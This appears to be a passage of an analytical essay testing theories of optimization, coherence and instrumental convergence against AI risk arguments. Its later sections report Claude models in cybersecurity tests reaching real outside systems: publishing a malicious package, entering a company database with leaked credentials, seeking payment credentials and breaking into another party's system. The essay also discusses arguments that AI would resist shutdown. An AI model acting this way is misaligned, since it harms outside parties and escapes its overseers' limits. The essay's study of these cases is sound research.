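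Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits, and admitted that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. He also proposed a sensible rule for when to attribute preferences to a system. An observer infers the system's goal from some of the evidence, and that goal must then predict enough of the remaining evidence to justify assuming it. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" predicts as much as "it wants to land heads". The rule could lead to advance predictions, but the essay contains none.

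In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system without using a preference ranking. It is a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Builders with a blueprint and materials qualify because they will replace a wall that someone removes at night, whereas colliding billiard balls don't because moving one changes where the others stop.

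One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it subtracts a small multiple of the slope, 4x(x² − 2), from its estimate x. If the multiple is 0.05, an estimate of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39, and approaches 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the next estimate is 1.2, and the program recovers. An estimate of −1 would lead to −1.414 instead, so the basin has an edge at zero.

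A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also an optimizing system by this definition. Flint contrasts it with a robot that carries the ball there. The robot can overcome more kinds of disturbance, such as a barrier it has to lift the ball over, and its target is easier to change, since a tiny change to its memory can give it a new destination. Flint thinks optimizing systems deserve special attention because they could reshape the world, and describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own basin of attraction.

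Flint acknowledges that mathematicians already have a name for his "optimizing systems", which is dynamical systems with attractors. Von Bertalanffy's water tank also qualifies, so calling something an optimizing system implies little beyond the recovery from disturbance that the definition requires. Until someone measures how robust or retargetable a particular AI system is, applying the term only redescribes it.

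*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) discusses whether optimization could have a universal scale, as information does. Theorems about what codes can and can't achieve justify using Shannon's bit to measure information, but optimization has no equally established result. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, states that optimizing systems still have no accepted formal definition. It describes this as a problem because the danger of powerful AI comes from its ability to optimize its environment strongly.

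*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) applies something close to Yudkowsky's rule. It scores a system by how well an observer can predict its behavior by assuming that it pursues a given goal with some level of competence. A mouse that always takes the fork leading to cheese scores 1 bit per choice, one that turns at random scores 0, and one that turns the right way 80 percent of the time scores 0.28. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that behavioral definitions have trouble with unattainable goals. Without some qualification, a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese it can't obtain, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer describes its world. In 1950, Taylor raised a similar objection to the cyberneticians' definition of purpose.

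### Coherence and instrumental convergence

Choices are coherent if they can be described as maximizing a single utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Suppose a shopper prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. In what economists call a money pump, the shopper would pay a cent for each swap and, after three swaps, have the original fruit and three cents less.

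In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system which doesn't maximize expected utility has vulnerabilities that waste its resources. He expected advanced AI systems to remove these vulnerabilities, and then to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged. He argued that even a chess-playing robot with no hostility toward anyone would resist being turned off, because it couldn't win games while off. The claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means is called instrumental convergence.

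Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument in 2021. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal behavior keeps options open for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and cares only about where it ends up. If each of the four end states is equally likely to be the one it values most, avoiding shutdown is best for three goals out of four, and with 99 rooms it is best for 99 out of 100.

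The theorem concerns optimal agents, but trained systems are rarely optimal. It also counts reward functions, which developers don't choose at random. A goal that rewards obeying shutdown requests is one of the exceptions, and the theorem doesn't show how hard it would be to train an AI system to have that goal.

### Must a capable agent be coherent?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first part of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). AI safety researchers had often cited theorems supposedly showing that agents that don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley found that none of the theorems shows this. The best-known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit expected utility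 if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't show that violating an axiom makes the agent worse off.

The disputed axiom is completeness, which requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who can't rank the two may still be unable to rank them when a dollar is added to the egg. An indifferent person would then prefer the egg with the dollar, so this is a gap in preferences rather than indifference. No utility function can represent the gap, because it would have to assign the album the same number as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, and those two must have different numbers.

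Such a person might trade the egg and dollar for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. Thornley showed that the person can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and dollar, they would keep the album. Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, meaning if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If the agent also knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead, the rule never requires it to act against its preferences. An agent can therefore avoid these money pumps without being coherent.

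One commenter replied that the theorems are clearly relevant to coherence whatever people call them, and challenged Thornley to describe a highly capable and useful system with incomplete preferences that doesn't seem foolish. The request was fair, because Thornley had shown only that such agents are possible, not that developers are likely to build them. But the disputed claim was supposed to be a theorem, so one possible exception refutes it. *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) made the claim precise and proved that it does not hold in general.

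*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argued that agents with gaps in their preferences would want to fill them. In its example, the two authors share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. John Wentworth ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, while David Lorell ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes the change from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they agree in advance to give up these vetoes with suitable probabilities, they can make pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely while anchovy stays equally likely. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni raises each one's expected utility by 0.1. The agreement gives the pair a complete ranking of the toppings.

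This is a good argument about groups that can make contracts, although it assumes that both members expect the same offers. It is less convincing for a single agent, who may have incomplete preferences without being made up of two parties who each know what they want. The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

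Another objection, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is that coherence predicts nothing, because any behavior maximizes some utility function, such as one that rewards exactly that behavior. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) answers this by making utility depend only on the final state, in a setting where an agent's actions have fully predictable results. Suppose a robot can move between any two rooms but always stays in the room where it starts. If one room were better than the others, the robot would do better by moving there, so its behavior is optimal only if every room is equally good.

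The theorem does rule something out, which answers Shah's objection for goals about a distant final state. It doesn't show that any real AI system has such goals. It also assumes no uncertainty and covers agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the time, so it doesn't apply to Thornley's rule, which requires remembering rejected options. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the weaker conclusion that coherence arguments describe a pressure toward goal-directedness. That seems more reasonable than claiming a law, but it leads to a prediction only if someone can estimate how strong the pressure is.

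### What capable agents must have learned

Other theorems start from what an agent can do instead of how it chooses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to achieve many different goals must have learned how its environment works. This result is more informative than the Conant-Ashby theorem, under which a fixed response can count as a model.

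The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent must see the current state completely. The probability P that an action leads from one state to another must not change over time. Goals may consist of several steps, and n is the largest number of steps in a goal. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal with at least 90 percent of the best possible probability. Richens and colleagues proved that someone who can observe the agent's choices for suitable goals can then estimate each P with an error of at most

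√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this is about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps.

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. Suppose a door opens 70 percent of the time when pushed, and the agent will push it ten times. The agent can aim for either more than six openings or six or fewer. The first has a probability of 0.65, so a good agent pursues it. If the dividing line is seven, the probability of more than seven openings is only 0.38, so the agent should pursue the other option. An observer can infer roughly how often the door opens from the point where the agent switches, without inspecting its internal workings.

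The bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent may therefore perform well on most tasks without having learned about rare accidents. Richens and colleagues also proved that when an agent must achieve its goal at the next step, even optimal choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

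They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The estimates were still accurate on average, and their error shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result holds under somewhat weaker assumptions, at least in small environments.

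Richens and colleagues conclude from a theorem that any general agent must have a world model, however it is trained, and that safety researchers could extract the model and use it to check plans. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. It also doesn't predict the agent's goals, which it takes as given. An AI system could have an excellent model of the world and still not seek resources or resist shutdown.

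The theorem requires the agent to see everything relevant. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, relaxed this requirement by placing the agent in one of several environments without telling it which. They proved that if two environments require different actions in the same visible situation, a nearly optimal agent must have different memories in the two. If its memory also contains enough information to predict the value of certain test goals, one can approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities from that memory.

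Yamin and colleagues illustrated this with a corridor that ends in a fork. In one version the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. Agents without memory reached the correct end in only 19 percent of trials, worse than guessing, because many dithered at the fork. Agents with some form of memory succeeded in 75 to 88 percent. On the agents' first visit to the fork, their internal states didn't reveal which version they were in. After they had tried one arm and returned, a simple classifier could identify the version from the internal states of agents with memory with at least 97 percent accuracy. The researchers had designed the corridor to match their assumptions, so the result doesn't show how often real tasks meet the theorem's conditions.

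### Measurements on language models

Experiments on language models can test these theories more directly. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully a model uses its abilities. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choices would give a tower of 15 cm, and a model's measuring skill should allow it to reach 18 cm. If it reaches only 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.67. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on some tasks. They could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little.

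Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the coherence of 23 models' preferences by asking them to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Larger models were more consistent. For the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, whereas random answers would give 25 percent. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time.

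These results support the expectation that preferences become more coherent with capability, but with two reservations. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so the experiment couldn't distinguish a gap in preferences from indifference. Distinguishing them would have required Thornley's test of improving one option slightly. Larger models also fitted hyperbolic discounting better, which produces preference reversals. For example, suppose a model divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1t if it arrives in t months. It will choose $1,000 now over $1,500 in ten months, since the later sum is worth $750 to it. But it will choose $1,500 in 40 months over $1,000 in 30, and then switch to the $1,000 when 30 months have passed.

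The study also tested part of instrumental convergence, with mixed results. Larger models more consistently treated intermediate states as means to an end. They were also more opposed to changes in their own values, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes. But on average, more capable models didn't show a stronger preference for outcomes that would give an AI system non-coercive power, and larger models tended to strongly dislike coercive power, with some exceptions. If capability alone produced a desire for power, we would expect these preferences to rise with capability. However, these are only stated preferences, and a model may act differently when power would help it finish a task.

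Larger models also had preferences more similar to one another's, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. If the data also explain why those preferences are consistent, the finding may not apply to capable agents that aren't trained on human writing.

In "The Hot Mess of AI" (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues examined whether the mistakes of more capable models become more systematic. They divided error into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which doesn't. If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers called the share of error due to variance "incoherence". Incoherence rose the longer models spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size depended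 on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues inferred that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That is useful evidence against assuming that greater capability always makes errors more systematic. But incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. For example, if squared bias falls from 12 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 16 to 3 while incoherence rises from 25 to 67 percent. The study is also compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because a model can answer short questions about its preferences consistently and still make erratic mistakes during long tasks.

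### Complex systems and active inference

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Utility Engineering*, has also argued for treating AI safety as a complex-systems problem. In essays with Thomas Woodside in 2022 and a later textbook, he described AI systems and the organizations that build them as systems whose failures often have no single cause, and he recommended methods from safety engineering, such as several layers of protection and a good safety culture. These methods have helped in other industries, but whether they work for AI depends on details such as whether the layers fail independently. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, together they miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if they miss the same actions.

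Hendrycks has also suggested that competition could act like natural selection and favor AI systems that spread copies of themselves. Mazeika and colleagues looked for a related preference and found that models moderately favored outcomes in which systems similar to themselves multiplied, a result they call preliminary. This finding doesn't show that selection produced the stated preference. Showing that would require evidence that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection.

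Friston and colleagues have proposed active inference as a basis for AI systems that share explicit models of the world. People could inspect the beliefs and preferences in such models more easily than those in a large neural network. This is an advantage if the models stay understandable as they grow, but a designer can make a model explicit without adopting the free-energy principle. Active inference represents preferences as expectations, so a badly chosen expectation could cause the same trouble as a badly chosen reward. Showing that the design is safer would require comparing it with other systems of similar ability on the same tasks.

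## What the record implies for AI risk arguments

Theories of optimization and agency resemble the nine frameworks in one obvious way, which is that their proponents expect them to hold for very different kinds of system. A skeptic could therefore argue against them from history:

1. Theories that claimed to cover organisms, machines and societies alike have rarely produced universal laws.
2. General theories of optimization and agency are theories of this kind.
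3. A conclusion deserves less confidence if it rests only on a theory of a kind that has usually failed.

If all three premises are true, any AI risk argument that rests on a general theory of agency alone deserves a discount.

### How poor is the record?

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next unifying framework will succeed. The rule assumes that, before any trials, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). None of the nine frameworks established the universal law its advocates hoped for, so s is 0, n is 9 and the estimate is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

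The result depends heavily on how one counts.

| Way of counting | Successes | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal laws among the nine frameworks | 0 | 9 | 9% |
| The same, but treating the nine as three independent attempts | 0 | 3 | 20% |
| Adding thermodynamics, universality classes and natural selection as successes | 3 | 12 | 29% |
| Success means an advance prediction outside the original field | 2 | 9 | 27% |
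| Success means a tool still in use | 9 | 9 | 91% |

The nine cases are not a random sample, and adding three famous successes triples the estimate. The rule also treats the trials as independent, but the frameworks borrowed from one another. Conant and Ashby, for example, measured regulation with Shannon's entropy. Nobody knows how many independent attempts the cases amount to, and three is only a guess. The estimate can also be 9 percent or 91 percent, depending on what counts as success.

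The first premise is better supported as a comparison between theories than as a claim about frequency. The general theories that worked came with checkable conditions and a reason why other details didn't matter. Frameworks that claimed universality without these did badly.

### Are theories of agency the same kind of theory?

AI risk arguments resemble the grand unifying frameworks in scope, since Yudkowsky's measure of optimization covers evolution and brains as well as machines. But some newer results, such as the proof that general agents must have learned a model of their environment, state their conditions as precisely as thermodynamics does. The track record of earlier frameworks gives little reason to doubt what such a theorem implies about a system once someone has confirmed that the system meets its conditions.

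Selection might also make the details of an AI system unimportant. Developers keep the versions that achieve their goals, whatever the design, much as natural selection keeps genes that raise fitness, whatever their effect on the body. This is probably the best defense of a general theory of agency. But training selects only for performance on the training tasks, and two systems that do equally well on those can behave differently elsewhere. The second premise therefore holds for sweeping claims about what any capable agent would want, but not for every theorem about agents.

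The third premise is reasonable for people who can't check a theory themselves, but discounting a risk argument doesn't provide evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks a disaster is 90 percent likely if a certain theory is right and, on other evidence, 30 percent likely if it is wrong. If they give the theory even odds, their overall estimate is 60 percent. Cutting the theory's chances to 1 in 11 lowers the estimate to about 35 percent, which is closer to the 30 percent supported by the other evidence, not close to zero.

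### Ngo's request for predictions

People who work on AI risk have argued about this for years. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum as mass times velocity and prove theorems about it, but biologists can't write a simple equation for fitness in terms of an organism's traits, because fitness depends on practically everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was messy too, and that theories of ideal reasoning would be a poor guide to the AI systems people were worried about.

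The comparison of intelligence with fitness is less discouraging than Ngo made it sound, since Hamilton used the concept of fitness to make a successful prediction about wasps. If intelligence is like fitness, general theories of it could also make some successful predictions.

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky began a series of written conversations about AI risk. Yudkowsky held that sufficiently capable AI systems would, by default, choose actions for their consequences, roughly as expected utility theory describes, and that this would make them very hard to control. In the second conversation, the two discussed how anyone could know this.

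Ngo began with Yudkowsky's earlier focus on the idea that AI would improve itself recursively. AI had instead advanced quickly through larger-scale training. Yudkowsky agreed that this had surprised him, but said his argument was correct and he had applied it to the wrong subject. He still expected recursive self-improvement once AI was capable enough, and said something else had happened first. Ngo answered that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the theory less relevant, and Yudkowsky accepted this. Pearl's population forecast, which left out the baby boom, failed because it lacked the same premise.

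Ngo then asked which successful predictions people had made using expected utility theory. He argued that clever people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to have applications that nobody had thought of. In later discussion he compared applying expected utility theory to large neural networks with applying fluid dynamics to the economy, where the equations don't apply just because money is said to flow.

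Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions are so basic that people mistake them for common sense. It predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they act. It also predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Evolutionary psychology similarly predicts that people enjoy sex. He counted this as a success, though an obvious one, because organisms might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. He also said that "we have only two major datapoints", natural selection and humans, and that anyone who declines to reason from them will rely on some unstated theory. He added that he would be far more confident if he had a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, as in thermodynamics.

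Yudkowsky is right that old data can support a theory and that forecasting AI requires assumptions. But data support a theory over a rival only if the data were less likely under the rival. People are just as likely to pick up $50 bills if their wants are local and change with the situation as if they consistently steer toward some distant outcome. Only consistent steering leads to the conclusions that worried Yudkowsky, so his everyday examples do little to support them.

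He did offer one advance prediction about AI. He expected that a large network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem would weigh outcomes by value and possible futures by likelihood, and would roughly multiply the two when dividing limited resources among plans. Ngo wanted predictions that had already succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues' finding about how larger models value gambles partly supports the prediction about AI, but those models were answering survey questions, not dividing resources.

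John Wentworth later suggested a test in biology. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance A plus a unit of fuel into B, and can turn B back into A without recovering the fuel. Running both reactions at once only burns fuel. The theory predicts that one can assign a value to every substance in the cell so that the cell suppresses any reaction that lowers total value. If both reactions ran freely, B would have to be worth at least as much as A plus the fuel, and A at least as much as B, which is impossible unless the fuel is worthless. Wentworth expected that biologists who found an exception would discover that the cell benefited from it in some unnoticed way. He said that if they found no such benefit, it would be a big strike against the theory.

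This is the kind of answer Ngo asked for, and it resembles how astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from Uranus's orbit. Biochemists already know that cells usually avoid running such opposing reactions together, so the exceptions are the more informative part of the test. Even a complete success would mainly show that evolution makes metabolism efficient. It wouldn't establish what an AI system would want after training on human text.

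In another conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky counted GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about it. So Ngo and Yudkowsky both gave extra weight to advance predictions, and they disagreed about how much confidence is reasonable without them.

Ngo has since moved much closer to the position he criticized. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes the principles of agency as "scale-free" and concludes that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI alignment. This is a unifying framework, and his old question about successful predictions applies to it too.

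### Which arguments need a universal law?

Some risk arguments depend on every capable agent behaving alike. One such argument is that any sufficiently intelligent AI system would resist being shut down, however its developers built and trained it. The discount applies in full to this claim. Byrnes makes a related argument in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, that a principle that applies equally to bacteria and human brains is probably a bad starting point for understanding brains, because most interesting questions about brains have no counterpart in bacteria.

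Other arguments depend only on the claim that a behavior is possible, or likely after a certain kind of training. One example is the argument that a model that learns to exploit flaws in its training tasks will also break rules elsewhere. The evidence for this comes from experiments on training, so the failures of earlier frameworks hardly affect it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such experiment. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, none of eight standard Claude models carried out the attack. A variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. The weakest part of such an argument is the assumption that ordinary training is enough like the training in the experiment.

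A third group of arguments rests on what AI systems have already done. Most of Anthropic's assessment concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Taking these events seriously doesn't require a theory of agency, and the failures of cybernetics and catastrophe theory don't make them less certain.

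The incidents are mixed evidence about instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email account, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. Seeking money for an unrelated goal is what the theory predicts. But an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its own task impossible, tried to abort the task and later tried seven more times to give up. When these attempts failed, it broke into another party's system. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other models or tried to conceal what they had done.

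The models were also not very coherent. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since. An agent that consistently maximized one utility function would have no reason to act differently depending on how recently it had read the same instruction. The model also explained away evidence that the internet was real. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence separately, judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, while the model in the incident clearly said so about 1 percent of the time.

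Anthropic then ran eight models through a simulated test with no permitted solution. The share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82 percent for Mythos 5. It was 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic considers that model more capable than Mythos 5. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine this behavior. The exact rates are uncertain because an automated auditor was trying to provoke harm and models sometimes correctly concluded that they were in a simulation.

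In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. So the behavior didn't depend on the model being falsely told it was offline.

Observed behavior shows what some systems did under some conditions. Extending these results to much more capable systems requires assumptions about what will stay the same. Yudkowsky's warning about unstated theories applies here, and so does the discount, which should grow the more the systems in the forecast differ from those tested.

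### Reassuring theories

The same standard applies to arguments that AI will be safe. One is that all growth follows an S-shaped curve, so AI progress must level off before it becomes dangerous. Even if progress levels off, the curve doesn't determine where, as Pearl's ceiling for the American population showed. A second argument is that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover morality and act on it, and a third is that more capable systems always become too erratic to pursue a harmful goal. Each argument depends on a law about all minds or all growing things, and none of these laws has a better record of advance predictions than the theories behind the alarming arguments.

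Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that people demand advance predictions very selectively. He said that one essay arguing for gradual AI progress spent much of its length explaining why its theories shouldn't have to fit even the known history of human evolution. The complaint is fair, and it applies to some of his opponents' reasoning. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* argued that evolution hadn't mainly selected chimpanzees for developing technology, because they had no accumulating culture to build on. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo didn't expect later ones to make large gains from this source. His argument also explains known history rather than resting on a confirmed advance prediction.

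Pointing out that the real world is messy is also not reassuring by itself. Ngo suggested that messiness predictably makes abstractions less applicable, but Yudkowsky objected that this is uninformative unless one can say which way the outcome will shift. Mythos 5's reasoning was biased and inconsistent, and those faults made it more dangerous in the tests.

### From general theories to particular systems

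A thermostat quiz in Byrnes's essay shows the value of working from the mechanism, because anyone who knows the wiring can answer it in seconds. Two thermostats, one set to 18 °C and the other to 21 °C, control the same heater. If the heater runs only when both call for heat, the room stays near 18 °C, because the first thermostat stops calling for heat above that temperature. If either thermostat can start the heater, the room stays near 21 °C.

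For AI, the first step is to state the conditions under which a behavior is expected. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe, partly because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. An auditor can build a test from the claim that "models may attack outside systems when a task has no permitted solution", but not from one as vague as "capable models break rules".

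The next step is to check the proposed cause in the system itself. Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 had received too little of the training that rewards a model for accepting failure instead of getting around a legitimate obstacle. Researchers took a version from midway through training and trained it further with more tasks of this kind. On a scale where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This result supports the proposed cause, which developers can change, but it covers only one model and one set of simulated scenarios.

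Predictions should then come before the next result. Suppose developers are about to run a more capable model, with improved training, through the simulated test on which Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm in 33 percent of runs. Someone who thinks capability drives the behavior could publish a forecast of 50 percent, and someone who thinks better training can suppress it could publish a forecast of 15 percent. They would have to agree beforehand on the scenario, the number of runs and what counts as severe harm, so that neither could reinterpret the result.
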